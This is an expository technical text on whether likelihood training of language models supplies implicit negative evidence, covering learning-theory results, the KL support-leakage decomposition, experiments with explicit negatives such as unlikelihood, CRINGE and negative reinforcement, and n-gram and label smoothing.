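If an event does not occur in n reports, the range from 0 to 3/n is a 95% confidence interval for its rate. *Missing data as data* (2022) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The upper limit is 3% after 100 breakfast sentences and three in a million after a million, and it is the same for "cocoa" as for "gravel" if neither appears. Because the interval always includes some positive rates as well as zero, absence from a finite sample can show that an output is rare, but not that it is impossible.

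### Learners that use absence and learners that do not

A learner benefits from this evidence only if it models where its data come from. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) compared two learners that differ in this respect. A generative learner estimates the probability distribution the sentences come from, while a discriminative learner estimates a rule for labelling sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical and assumes nothing about how the sentences were chosen.

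Their artificial language had four verbs and three sentence structures, which differed only in word order. The training set contained 96 sentences, 72 of them grammatical:

| Verb | Structure 1 | Structure 2 | Structure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 grammatical | 9 grammatical | 6 ungrammatical |
| 2 | 3 ungrammatical | 18 grammatical | 3 ungrammatical |
| 3 | 18 grammatical | 3 ungrammatical | 3 ungrammatical |
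| 4 | 18 grammatical | never shown | 6 ungrammatical |

Hsu and Griffiths tested whether a learner would accept verb 4 in structure 2. Their generative learner, a hierarchical Bayesian model, estimates how often each verb takes each structure and how much verbs vary in general. They trained it only on the grammatical sentences. Verb 4 had 18 chances to appear in structure 2 and never did, so the model estimated the probability of that combination as close to zero and classified it as ungrammatical.

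The discriminative learner was a logistic regression trained on all 96 sentences and their labels. It had a separate weight for each verb, each structure and each combination of the two. No training example contained the missing combination, so that weight stayed at zero. But structure 2 was grammatical in 27 of 30 examples and verb 4 in 18 of 24, so both of those weights were positive, and the model classified the combination as grammatical.

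Hsu and Griffiths then taught the language to 22 people. Everyone received the same sentences and information about which were grammatical. In the generative condition, an adult speaker produced all the grammatical sentences and a child produced all the ungrammatical ones. In the discriminative condition, participants guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and then learned whether they were right. The generative condition suggests that the adult's sentences are a sample of the language, whereas the discriminative condition is more like a quiz with arbitrary questions.

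People in the generative condition overwhelmingly rejected verb 4 in structure 2, while most in the discriminative condition accepted it (p = 0.007). But the generative condition made people too strict. They accepted verb 1 in its two permitted structures only 68% and 72% of the time, compared with 100% in the discriminative condition. Many had assumed that a verb could take only one structure.

This experiment was small, with 11 people in each condition, but Hsu and Griffiths (2016) reported it again in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* alongside two new experiments that gave the same result. One included an extra verb that could take two structures, and the other was about contractions. In a further version, people in the generative condition saw no ungrammatical sentences, which is closer to maximum-likelihood training. The difference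 was in the same direction but only marginally statistically significant.

The sentences participants produced are also relevant to language models, which produce text and do not usually judge it. When participants in the original experiment described scenes, even those in the discriminative condition used structure 2 in only 20% of their sentences with verb 4, and the two conditions did not differ significantly. Participants in both conditions had apparently learned the frequencies, but treated a low frequency as a sign of ungrammaticality only when they thought the sentences were a sample of the language.

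A language model trained by maximum likelihood estimates a distribution over outputs, so it is a generative learner. The one exception arises in fine-tuning, where developers often compute the loss only on the answers. The model then estimates how answers are distributed given a question, but not how questions are distributed, so the absence of some kind of question from the training set is not evidence of anything.

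### Failed predictions and the ideal learner

In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) argued that Gold's results do not apply if a random process generates the sentences that a learner hears. They worked with simple recurrent networks, which are small neural networks that read a sentence one word at a time and predict the next word. On their account, a learner gets implicit negative evidence whenever it predicts a word that does not appear.

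This is the softmax update described in psychological terms. One failed prediction is weak evidence against a word, since "coffee" is a good word in the breakfast sentences even though it is absent from 70% of them. The evidence comes from failures beyond the number that the word's true probability would produce. In a critical reply, Marcus (1999) addressed the separate question of whether such networks remove the need for language-specific learning mechanisms.

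Chater and Vitányi proved what this kind of learning could achieve in principle. Their ideal learner considers every computer program that could have generated the text so far, including programs that use random numbers. Each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so the learner favours simple explanations. The text can come from any process a computer could simulate. Its sentences must all be grammatical, but they need not be independent of one another.

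Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the true source, and let Δ be the total probability the learner gives, at some position in the text, to words the grammar forbids there. The proof combines an upper limit on the learner's total loss with a lower limit on the loss from each overgeneralisation.

The shortest program for the true source has a weight of 2^(−K), so the learner's probability for any text is at least 2^(−K) times the true probability. The learner's total loss can therefore exceed the true source's by at most K bits, however long the text is.

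The cost comes from normalisation. If the learner gives probability Δ to forbidden words, only 1 − Δ remains for the permitted ones. This adds at least log2(1/(1 − Δ)) bits to the average loss at that position, which is at least 1.44 × Δ. Adding up the cost over the whole text gives

expected total of Δ over all positions ≤ K / 1.44 ≈ 0.69 × K

(The printed theorem divides by log_e 2 where the proof gives log_2 e, which makes the stated bound about twice as large.)

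The total is finite even for an endless text, so the average overgeneralisation per word must approach zero. If the source took 10,000 bits to describe, a learner guessing every word of an infinite text would produce at most about 6,900 forbidden words on average, or fewer than seven per million over the first billion words.

A learner could also avoid overgeneralising by never predicting anything new. Chater and Vitányi rule this out with a companion theorem, which limits how often the next word is one whose probability the learner has underestimated by a large factor. In the long run, their learner does not keep predicting "gravel" or giving "cocoa" far too low a probability.

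The theorem is about an ideal learner whose predictions no computer can calculate exactly, and it does not establish how soon any particular error disappears. K also covers everything that affects what people say, including their knowledge of the world, so for real language it may be very large. The ideal learner is also not a maximum-likelihood learner. Its preference for short programs keeps it from memorising the text, and plain maximum likelihood has no such preference. Still, the theorem establishes that positive examples contain enough information to correct an overgeneralisation, which many people thought Gold had disproved.

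### How many samples maximum likelihood needs

In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) proved a finite-sample result for maximum likelihood itself. They assume that the class of candidate models is finite and contains the true distribution, that an unknown rule divides outputs into valid and invalid, and that every training example is valid.

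With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate that maximum likelihood selects gives invalid outputs a total probability of at most ε, provided that the number of independent samples is at least a constant times

(log(number of candidates) + log(1/δ)) / ε

The learner never finds out which outputs are invalid. Rittler and Chaudhuri call a slightly stronger version of this result "a vote of confidence for the naive training of generative models".

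The intuition is that probability outside the support is probability missing inside it. Take a candidate that gives more than ε of its probability to unsupported outputs. For each sample, divide the candidate's probability by the true probability. The average of this ratio under the true distribution is

sum over supported outputs of true probability × (candidate's probability / true probability)

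Suppose a candidate model puts more than ε of its probability on outputs that the true distribution never produces. For one sample, the average ratio of the candidate's probability to the true probability equals the candidate's total probability on supported outputs, because the true probabilities cancel. This total is less than 1 − ε, so the product of the ratios for n independent samples has an average below (1 − ε)^n.

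The candidate can be selected over the true distribution only if this product is at least 1. Because the product is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1 is no greater than its average, and so is at most (1 − ε)^n. This is the same formula as for a missing word, but here it applies to all the unsupported outputs together, however many there are. Multiplying this bound by the number of candidates gives an upper bound on the chance that any bad one is selected.

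With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, this argument requires about 1,700 samples to keep the off-support mass below 1%, and about 17,000 to keep it below 0.1%. This growth is slower than the usual rate for distinguishing two distributions that differ by ε, which is proportional to 1/ε², as in detecting a slight bias in a coin. Off-support mass is easier to detect because the true source never produces the outputs in question, so they can't appear by chance and raise the likelihood of a candidate that favours them.

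Rittler and Chaudhuri also proved that no "proper" learner, one that must choose a model from the class, can improve on the 1/ε rate in general. For any ε below 1/4 and any proper learner with at most 1/(8ε) samples, there is a case in which the learner exceeds the limit at least a quarter of the time.

Suppose one candidate source produces "tea" 98% of the time and "cocoa" 2%, while another produces "tea" 98% of the time and "gravel" 2%. Whichever of "cocoa" and "gravel" the true source never produces is invalid. With a limit of 1%, the theorem allows 12 samples, and the chance that all 12 are "tea" is 78%. When that happens, the learner can't tell the two sources apart, and for at least one of them it will pick the wrong candidate at least half of the time.

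The guarantee is hard to apply to large networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights could be any of 2^(16 billion) models. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so by this argument, keeping the off-support mass below 1% would take over a trillion independent samples. Real networks may need far fewer, since the calculation treats every setting of the weights as a separate candidate. Gradient descent may also fail to find the most likely candidate. And the guarantee does not hold if the class excludes the true distribution, because the best available model may then have considerable off-support mass.

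### Filtered data and missing opportunities

These results all assume that any output the source produces could have entered the sample. If an editor in the ten-A's example deleted every B before the learner saw the data, the A-or-B source would also yield ten A's with certainty. The likelihood ratio between the two sources would fall from 1,024 to 1, so B's absence from the same sample would no longer be evidence about the source.

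Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people allow for such filters. In their first experiment, 100 students saw pictures of small birds from an unexplored island, all of which had "plaxium blood". The researchers told some students that time had been short and the expedition had sampled only small birds. They told the others that the sample included only animals that had tested positive for plaxium blood. They then asked the students which other animals had it.

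A lizard with plaxium blood could have appeared in the sample if the expedition selected animals by their blood, but not if it sampled only small birds. The absence of lizards is therefore implicit negative evidence only in the first case. In all four of the paper's experiments, people extended the property to fewer kinds of animal when the expedition had selected by blood. Showing them five other animals without plaxium blood reduced this difference, as the paper's Bayesian model predicted, because explicit negative evidence adds little when absence has already provided implicit negative evidence.

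Maximum-likelihood training fits the distribution of the data after filtering and does not correct for the filter. When developers remove insults from a training set, the absence of insults is not evidence of how people write, but training still lowers their probability, as the developers intend. Filtering out good outputs has the same effect. If the developers discard all answers over 500 words, training lowers the probability of long answers in the same way.

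An output can also be missing because no occasion for it arose. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* divides the probability of hearing a permitted expression into two factors:

probability of hearing it = probability that the occasion arises × probability that the speaker then chooses it

A count of an expression gives only the product of two rates: how often an occasion for it arises, and how often speakers then choose it. A rate of 1% could mean that the occasion arises half the time and speakers choose the expression in 2% of those cases, or that the occasion arises 2% of the time and they choose it in half. Separating the two requires a record of the occasions as well. Next-token training provides this in part, because it conditions on the context and so counts each occurrence of "With breakfast she drank a cup of" as an occasion for "cocoa". But the text may leave out something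 that matters. If all 100 sentences describe a café that serves only tea and coffee, none of them was an occasion for "cocoa".

How much an absence should count therefore depends on how surprising it is. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two experiments that varied how likely an event was to be missing by chance. Participants' judgments about whether the absence was a coincidence or a real pattern were consistent with a simple Bayesian model.

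By the same reasoning, absence can most reduce a learner's confidence in the outputs that seemed most plausible. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* gives the example of a learner that is 90% sure one expression is permitted and would expect to hear it on 30% of occasions if it were. The learner is 60% sure of another expression, which it would expect to hear on only 4% of occasions if permitted. After six occasions with neither, the learner is 51% sure of the first expression and 54% sure of the second.

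That calculation treats the rates as known. Usually the learner is unsure how often a permitted word would occur, and the rate may vary from one author or book to another. Each further absence in the same book is then less informative than the last, because the absences may only mean that this author seldom uses the word. The evidence against the word, measured as a logarithm, grows in proportion to the number of absences if the rate is known, but only with the logarithm of that number if a single uncertain rate applies throughout.

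The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 breakfast sentences without "cocoa". It assumes that if "cocoa" is permitted, its rate varies independently between books and averages 10%, with low rates more common than high ones (a Beta(1, 9) distribution).

| Where the 100 sentences come from | Chance of no "cocoa" if it is permitted | Odds against its being permitted, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
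| One book | 8.3% | about 12 to 1 |
| Ten books, ten sentences each | 0.057% | about 1,760 to 1 |
| A hundred books, one sentence each | 0.0027% | about 37,600 to 1 |

The rule of three assumes independent samples, so its 3% limit is reasonable if the hundred sentences came from a hundred different books but much too low if they all came from one. Chater and Vitányi observe that real text has dependencies between sentences, paragraphs, sections and even whole articles. Maximum-likelihood training accounts for these dependencies only as far as the context reveals them. If the model's only context is "With breakfast she drank a cup of", the total gradient on "cocoa" is the same whether the sentences came from one book or a hundred.

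## The case that likelihood training supplies no negative evidence

A random sample contains evidence against outputs that never occur in it, but maximum likelihood may use that evidence poorly because its loss averages over only the outputs that did occur. Researchers who say that likelihood training supplies no negative evidence start from this property of the loss. Some argue from what demonstrations can teach, and others from the mathematics of the forward KL.

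### What demonstrations cannot teach

Goldberg wrote his essay because he could not at first see why chatbot developers used reinforcement learning, which is slow and expensive, when they could train on good answers written by people. The first explanation that convinced him comes from learning theory. If a learner sees only demonstrations, the demonstrator can lead it to a wrong hypothesis by withholding important examples, whether from malice or neglect. A learner that can produce its own answers and ask whether they are right avoids this problem, as long as the teacher replies truthfully. He writes that negative feedback is, in theory, "much more powerful".

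Like Gold's theorem, this is a worst-case argument, and a demonstrator who samples at random has no such control over the learner. But fine-tuning data are rarely a random sample, because developers choose the questions and which answers to keep.

Goldberg gives more weight to another argument, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on factual questions paired with correct answers. If the model learned the answer in pretraining, fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge. If it did not, fine-tuning still raises the probability of the correct answer, and the model may learn a general habit of giving definite answers even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Developers can't remove the examples that teach this habit because they don't know which answers the model learned in pretraining.

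When the model doesn't know the answer, the right reply is "I don't know". If the demonstrations never include that reply, training makes it less likely along with the wrong answers, just as it does with "cocoa", which is also valid but unseen. Developers can add examples of "I don't know", but Goldberg thinks the model would then learn to refuse certain kinds of question rather than the questions it can't answer.

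In reinforcement learning, invented answers tend to score badly. Goldberg suggests giving correct answers a very high score, abstentions a fairly low one and wrong answers a strongly negative one, though he warns that this is hard to get right. A list of correct answers can't show that a wrong answer is worse than abstaining. The likelihood loss doesn't distinguish "I don't know" from a confident falsehood, because both are replies other than the one in the data.

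### What the forward KL measures

The mathematical argument is that the forward KL has no terms for unseen outputs. This is why Meng and colleagues find "no direct constraints" on them, and why Aboulalaâ writes that the divergence "places zero penalty" on their probability. We can split the divergence into two parts to see how assigning probability to unseen outputs affects it.

Take one context. Let p be the distribution of the data, q the model's distribution, and S the support of p, meaning the set of outputs to which p gives a positive probability. Write q(S) for the total probability that the model gives to S. Dividing by this total gives the model's distribution restricted to S:

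q_S(x) = q(x) / q(S), for every x in S

So q(x) = q(S) × q_S(x), and substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(p || q) = sum over S of p(x) × log(p(x) / (q(S) × q_S(x)))

Since the p(x) sum to one, the factor q(S) comes out as a separate term:

KL(p || q) = −log q(S) + KL(p || q_S)

The term −log q(S) penalizes putting probability outside S, and the other term penalizes getting the proportions inside S wrong. Baumann, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling*, call the first term support leakage. Their finer version of the formula also separates seen from unseen supported outputs. They could compute every term because they had designed the source and knew all its probabilities.

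S is the set of outputs that the source distribution p supports, and the off-support mass, 1 − q(S), is the probability that the model q assigns to outputs outside S. Small amounts of off-support mass raise the loss very little. A mass of 1% adds 0.010 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), and 5% adds 0.051 nats.

Neglecting an output inside S can raise the divergence far more than a leak does. Suppose the data are 70% "tea" and 30% "coffee", and a model gives "coffee" only 1%. The divergence is 0.78 nats, and it would be infinite if the model gave "coffee" zero probability. Meng and colleagues are therefore wrong to add that a model can concentrate on part of the training data without penalty. The penalty is smaller for rare outputs because they have little weight in the average. Reducing an output's probability from its true frequency of 1% to one in a million adds about 0.08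 nats, still eight times as much as a 1% leak.

The leakage term depends only on the total probability outside S, not on which outputs have it or how bad they are. In training, p is the distribution of the training set, so S contains only the seen outputs, "tea" and "coffee". The half-trained model gave 9.0% to "cocoa" and 0.4% to "gravel". If these two figures were swapped, the model would produce "gravel" 9.0% of the time, but its training loss would still be 0.712.

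All of this applies within one context. Contexts that never occur in the training data don't contribute to the loss, so "no direct constraints" is literally true for them.

### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

The unequal costs explain why the forward KL is mode-covering. Suppose the source produces only "tea" (70%) and "coffee" (30%), and training must choose between two models that both fit it badly:

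| Model | tea | coffee | gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 63% | 27% | 10% | 0.105 | infinite |
| Narrow | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.357 |

The forward KL is lower for the broad model, even though a tenth of that model's output is "gravel". The reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, so it is infinite if the model produces anything the source never does. Leaving out "coffee" adds only 0.357 nats, so the reverse KL is lower for the narrow model, whose outputs are all valid. The reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it favours models that stay within part of the support.

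Developers who want to avoid "gravel" might prefer to minimise the reverse KL, but they would need to know the source's probability for each output the model produces. A training set doesn't supply those probabilities. The forward KL requires only an average over the data, which the training examples are enough to estimate. Using the training frequencies in place of the source's probabilities would give every unseen output an infinite penalty, including "cocoa".

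Mode-covering also doesn't protect outputs that are missing from the training set. The loss is averaged over the training set, which contains no "cocoa", so a model is penalized no more for giving "cocoa" zero probability than for giving "gravel" zero probability. If the average were taken over the source instead, and the source sometimes produced "cocoa", a model that gave it zero probability would have an infinite loss.

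Aboulalaâ connects mode-covering to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. A transformer can't raise the probability of its training sentences without also raising the probability of similar ones, which is how it can write anything new. Some of those similar sentences are false, and no term in the loss refers to truth.

### How small leaks add up

Even a small probability of unsupported tokens matters, because a model makes many predictions in one answer. If it gives 1% of its probability to unsupported tokens at every step, the chance that a 100-token output contains none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so about 63% of outputs contain at least one.

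| Leak per token | Cost per token (nats) | 100-token outputs affected | 500-token outputs affected | 1,000-token outputs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 9.5% | 39.4% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 63.4% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

The loss from a leak also accumulates, with a 1% leak per token adding 1.005 nats over 100 tokens, which is −log of the 37% chance of a clean output. But people usually judge models by their loss per token, where the leak is easy to miss. The likelihood-trained model in the unlikelihood experiments of Welleck and colleagues had a perplexity of 25.64. If that model had a 1% leak at every step, removing it would lower the perplexity only to 25.38.

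The calculation assumes the same leak at every step. If some outputs involve much riskier predictions than others, the errors cluster in those outputs, so the same average leak affects fewer outputs.

An unsupported token can also make the text after it worse. During training, the model always predicts the next token from real text, never from its own mistakes. Once it has written "a cup of gravel", the context is one that the data don't contain, and the loss doesn't directly constrain what comes next. Aboulalaâ assumes that the implausible tail of the vocabulary has about 3% of the probability at each step, and concludes that a 500-token output is practically certain to include an implausible token. On that assumption, the chance of avoiding one is about one in four million.

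Developers usually deal with this when the model generates text. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With a threshold of 95%, the half-trained breakfast model would keep "cocoa" and lose "gravel", but at 90% it would lose both. Truncation removes improbable tokens whether or not they are valid, so it helps only when the model already ranks the invalid ones lowest.

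### Why "no constraint" is too strong

In contexts that do occur in the training data, any probability that a normalised model gives to unseen outputs raises its loss. The half-trained model's loss exceeded the entropy of the data by 0.101 nats. It gives 90.6% of its probability to the two seen words, so the leakage term is −log(0.906), or 0.099 nats. The other 0.002 comes from its slightly wrong ratio of "tea" to "coffee". Nearly all of the avoidable loss therefore comes from the unseen words, which Aboulalaâ's phrase implies are not penalised.

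The leakage term even has the same form as an explicit penalty. If u is the total probability of all the unseen outputs, the term is

−log(1 − u)

This is the unlikelihood loss with all unseen outputs treated as a single unwanted token. Maximum likelihood therefore already penalizes unseen outputs, but only as a group.

The penalty depends on normalisation. In *The CRINGE Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested a language model that gives each token its own yes-or-no probability, so the probabilities need not sum to one. With only positive examples, such a model could give every token a probability near 1 without increasing its loss. Its loss therefore needs an extra term that lowers the probability of tokens that are neither correct nor marked as wrong. In a softmax model, the sum-to-one constraint lowers the probability of those tokens.

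Likelihood training still gives the designer no way to say which unseen outputs are bad, or how strongly to suppress them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback provides both. In the form that Aboulalaâ describes, it maximises

average reward − β × KL(model || original model)

where the average runs over the model's own outputs and β sets how closely it must stay to the original. The best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to

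original probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose acceptable outputs have a reward of 0, bad ones have a reward of −1, and β is 0.1. Each bad output's weight shrinks by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, so bad outputs with a combined probability of 1% would fall to about one in two million. An output with a reward of −2 would shrink by that factor twice. Actual training may stop well short of this optimum. The result also depends on the rewards, so if the scorer disliked cocoa, training would suppress "cocoa" just as effectively.

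### Experiments that add explicit negatives

Explicit negatives often make a large difference, which suggests that likelihood training does not extract all the negative evidence a model needs. However, few experiments isolate the reason.

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue 50-word passages for 100 words, choosing the most probable next word each time, and measured how many of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats.

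| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Penalty on words already used in the training passage | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Penalty on repetition in the model's own text | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | – |

Penalising repetition in the model's own text removed more than two-thirds of the repeats but improved perplexity only slightly, so the likelihood loss barely reflected this obvious fault. The decomposition predicts this for unfamiliar contexts, since few Wikipedia articles contain the same phrase four times in a row. However, always choosing the most probable word makes repetition worse, so the problem is partly how the model ranks its top choices, not only that it gives some probability to bad ones.

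The CRINGE loss of Adolphs and colleagues trains a model on sequences that people or a classifier marked as bad. For each token in a bad sequence, it picks an alternative from the model's most probable tokens and trains the model to give that alternative a higher logit. The model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and training repeats with the enlarged dataset. The table shows the share of a 400-million-parameter chatbot's replies that a classifier judged acceptable.

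| Model | Safe replies to toxic messages | Replies without contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 79.3% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 86.7% | 92.3% |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| CRINGE, repeated rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% |

These gains are large, but the original chatbot wasn't fine-tuned on the positive examples either, so they don't show how much the negatives added to the positives. In the safety evaluation, the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the training data, though a different grading tool gave similar results. The chatbot had also learned from Reddit conversations, where toxic messages often get toxic replies. It had therefore seen bad replies in training, and likelihood training had reproduced them as it should. The experiment shows that explicit negatives can override bad examples in the data, but it doesn't test whether an output's absence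 from the data can count against it.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, separated the two kinds of example more cleanly by fine-tuning two copies of Mistral-7B, an open language model. They trained one copy on questions with correct answers and the other on the same questions with incorrect answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, they subtracted the second copy's log-probability for each option from the first's and chose the option with the highest result.

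| Examples used | School science questions (ARC) | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Correct answers | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| Correct and incorrect answers | 81.2% | 96.3% |

On the science questions, doubling the incorrect examples from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the correct examples added less than one point on average. Plausible wrong answers to the same question worked best.

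Hamdan and Yuret also found that training on correct answers lowered the probability of text unrelated to the subject, but hardly lowered that of plausible wrong answers. This is direct evidence that the implicit push against unseen outputs can be weakest where developers most need it. Yet the copy trained on wrong answers gave correct answers a lower probability, although it had seen none during fine-tuning, so likelihood training can suppress a meaningful class of unseen outputs.

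The experiment covers only the choice between given options, because the two-copy model can't easily write text. Some of the gain may come simply from correcting a bias towards common phrases. A copy trained on mismatched answers learns how common a phrase is regardless of the question, and the method subtracts that copy's log-probabilities. Even answers taken from an unrelated test raised the science score to 70%.

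Training on wrong answers can also help a model without those answers serving as negatives. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate long solutions that all ended in wrong answers. It still did much better on a mathematics competition than the comparison model, though 5–10% worse than a model trained on correct solutions. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) added five incorrect solutions for each of 512 correct ones, which raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 20.4% to 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. Wrong solutions contain many sound steps, so an improvement after adding them does not by itself show that a model has learned what to avoid.

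In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by training on one kind of feedback at a time. Two models attempted each of 7,500 mathematics problems eight times, and an automatic checker marked the answers. One version of the training only reinforced correct answers, and another only penalised incorrect ones.

With Qwen3-4B, penalties alone raised accuracy on the test problems to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for a standard method that uses both penalties and reinforcement. Reinforcing only correct answers did not improve this model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcing only correct answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the trained model did worse than the original when given more than eight attempts at each problem.

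Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. Reinforcing one correct solution also lowers the probability of other correct solutions, whereas penalising a wrong one can raise their probability if the model already gives sensible alternatives high probability. The loss of variety may also be greater here than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model generated the correct answers itself, so training kept reinforcing outputs that were already likely.

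The choice of negatives matters too. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. They used these as the worse answers in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. They applied DPO to models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and it improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by an average of 2.03% across seven tests. The convincing wrong solutions were the only source of negatives they tried that beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models. Because reinforcement learning had already penalised wrong answers, the comparison shows the value of better negatives rather than the value of using negatives at all.

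Explicit negatives can also do damage. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the good and bad answers, so it can fall even when the good answer becomes less probable, as long as the bad answer's log-probability falls further. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) observed this with pairs of software commands that differed by only a few tokens. The log-probabilities of both the correct and the incorrect commands fell during training. The lost probability must have gone to outputs outside these pairs, and the loss does not control which ones.

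## How smoothing keeps unseen outputs possible

A model that simply counts words assigns zero probability to every output absent from its training sample. This rules out bad outputs without explicit negatives, but it also rules out every good output that the sample missed. All practical language models therefore include some smoothing, and how strongly absence counts against an output depends on the amount of smoothing and which outputs gain probability from it.

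### Zeros in count-based models

Before neural networks took over, the best language models were n-gram models, which predict the next word from the previous n − 1 words and ignore everything earlier. Their maximum-likelihood estimate is a ratio of counts:

probability of a word = (times it followed the context) / (times the context occurred)

"Cocoa" and "gravel" have a count of zero after the breakfast context, so both immediately get a probability of exactly zero, whereas a softmax model needs long training to get close to zero. Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues point out in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) that the model then gives zero probability to any string containing even one unseen word sequence of length n. Most possible sequences are unseen, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences and a billion words of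 training text can contain at most a billion of them. If "cup of cocoa" appears even once in the test text, the loss on "cocoa" is −log 0, which makes the average loss over the whole test infinite.

The simplest remedy is add-λ smoothing, which acts as if every word had followed every context λ extra times. With a vocabulary of V words:

probability of a word = (its count + λ) / (times the context occurred + V × λ)

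Suppose V is 50,000 and λ is 0.01, so smoothing adds 500 imaginary occurrences to each context. Suppose also that ten different words have followed one context so far.

| Times the context occurred | All unseen words together | Each unseen word |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.3% | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.8% | 1 in 1,050,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 100 million |

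With no data at all, each word would have a probability of 1 in 50,000, so a hundred occurrences of the context without "gravel" lower its probability by only a sixth. A million lower it by a factor of 2,000. Smoothing therefore limits the effect of absence most when a context has little data, and most contexts in real text are rare. In this example, smoothing also sharply lowers the probability of common words, so a word seen in 70 of the 100 occurrences gets only 11.7%. A smaller λ would reduce this distortion, but add-λ smoothing never worked as well as other smoothing methods.

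The better methods differ mainly in how they divide the reserved probability. Add-λ gives "cocoa" and "gravel" equal shares. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing mixes in the predictions of a model with a shorter context, so a word that often follows "of" gets a larger share after "cup of". That may favour "gravel" because of phrases such as "a truckload of gravel". Kneser–Essen–Ney smoothing bases a word's share on how many different contexts it has followed, which keeps "Francisco" from getting a large share everywhere just because "San Francisco" is common. Good–Turing estimation, which a later section explains, uses the counts to set how much probability to reserve.

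### Label smoothing

Label smoothing does something similar for neural networks by changing the training target. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) proposed it to make image classifiers less confident. The usual target gives the observed output a probability of 1 and everything else zero. The smoothed target spreads a small share, ε, evenly over all V outputs:

target for v = (1 − ε) × 1[v is the observed output] + ε/V

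For every output except the observed one, the gradient on the logit changes from p_v to

gradient on z_v = p_v − ε/V

With smoothing, the downward push on an unseen output weakens as its probability falls toward ε/V and stops there. Below that value the gradient is negative, so another example of "cup of tea" raises the logit of "gravel". With ε at 0.1 and 50,000 tokens, ε/V is 1 in 500,000. If "tea" always followed the context, the loss would be lowest when its logit was about 13 above the others, whereas without smoothing the gap would keep growing without limit.

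Malagutti and colleagues prove that label smoothing is equivalent to add-λ smoothing in an n-gram model. The equivalence needs care, because their proof applies the pull towards the uniform distribution once per context, so its influence fades as the context recurs. The objective in their main text applies it once per occurrence, as ordinary label smoothing does. The matching λ then grows with the number of occurrences, n:

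λ = n × ε / ((1 − ε) × V)

With ε at 0.1, λ is about 0.0002 after 100 occurrences and 2.2 after a million. At the optimum, the unseen words in the table would together have 10.0% of the probability in every row. Ordinary label smoothing therefore limits how far a word's absence from the data can lower its probability, however much data there is.

Despite this, smoothing often improves predictions. Malagutti and colleagues converted several n-gram smoothing methods into penalties for neural networks and trained small transformers on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity on test text fell from 147.1 without these penalties to 142.1 with add-λ and 137.4 with Jelinek–Mercer. On a dataset this small, plain likelihood training apparently took too much probability away from outputs that later occurred.

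Fine-tuning shows a similar excess. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned open models with and without label smoothing and compared their confidence on multiple-choice questions with their accuracy. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.6 percentage points without smoothing and 2.8 with it, while accuracy barely changed (60.0% and 60.3%). The model trained without smoothing was overconfident, meaning it gave too little probability to the options it did not choose.

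### Smoothing that nobody adds on purpose

Most developers of large language models train without label smoothing, but their models are still smoothed because finite weights keep the logits finite. Huang and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on how spread out a prediction is. The sizes of the output weights and the context embedding limit the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For a given length, the prediction is most concentrated when one logit is high and all the others are equal. With 50,000 tokens, a length of 10 leaves at least 69% of the probability on the other tokens, a length of 15 leaves at least 1.5%, and a length of 20 leaves at least 0.01%.

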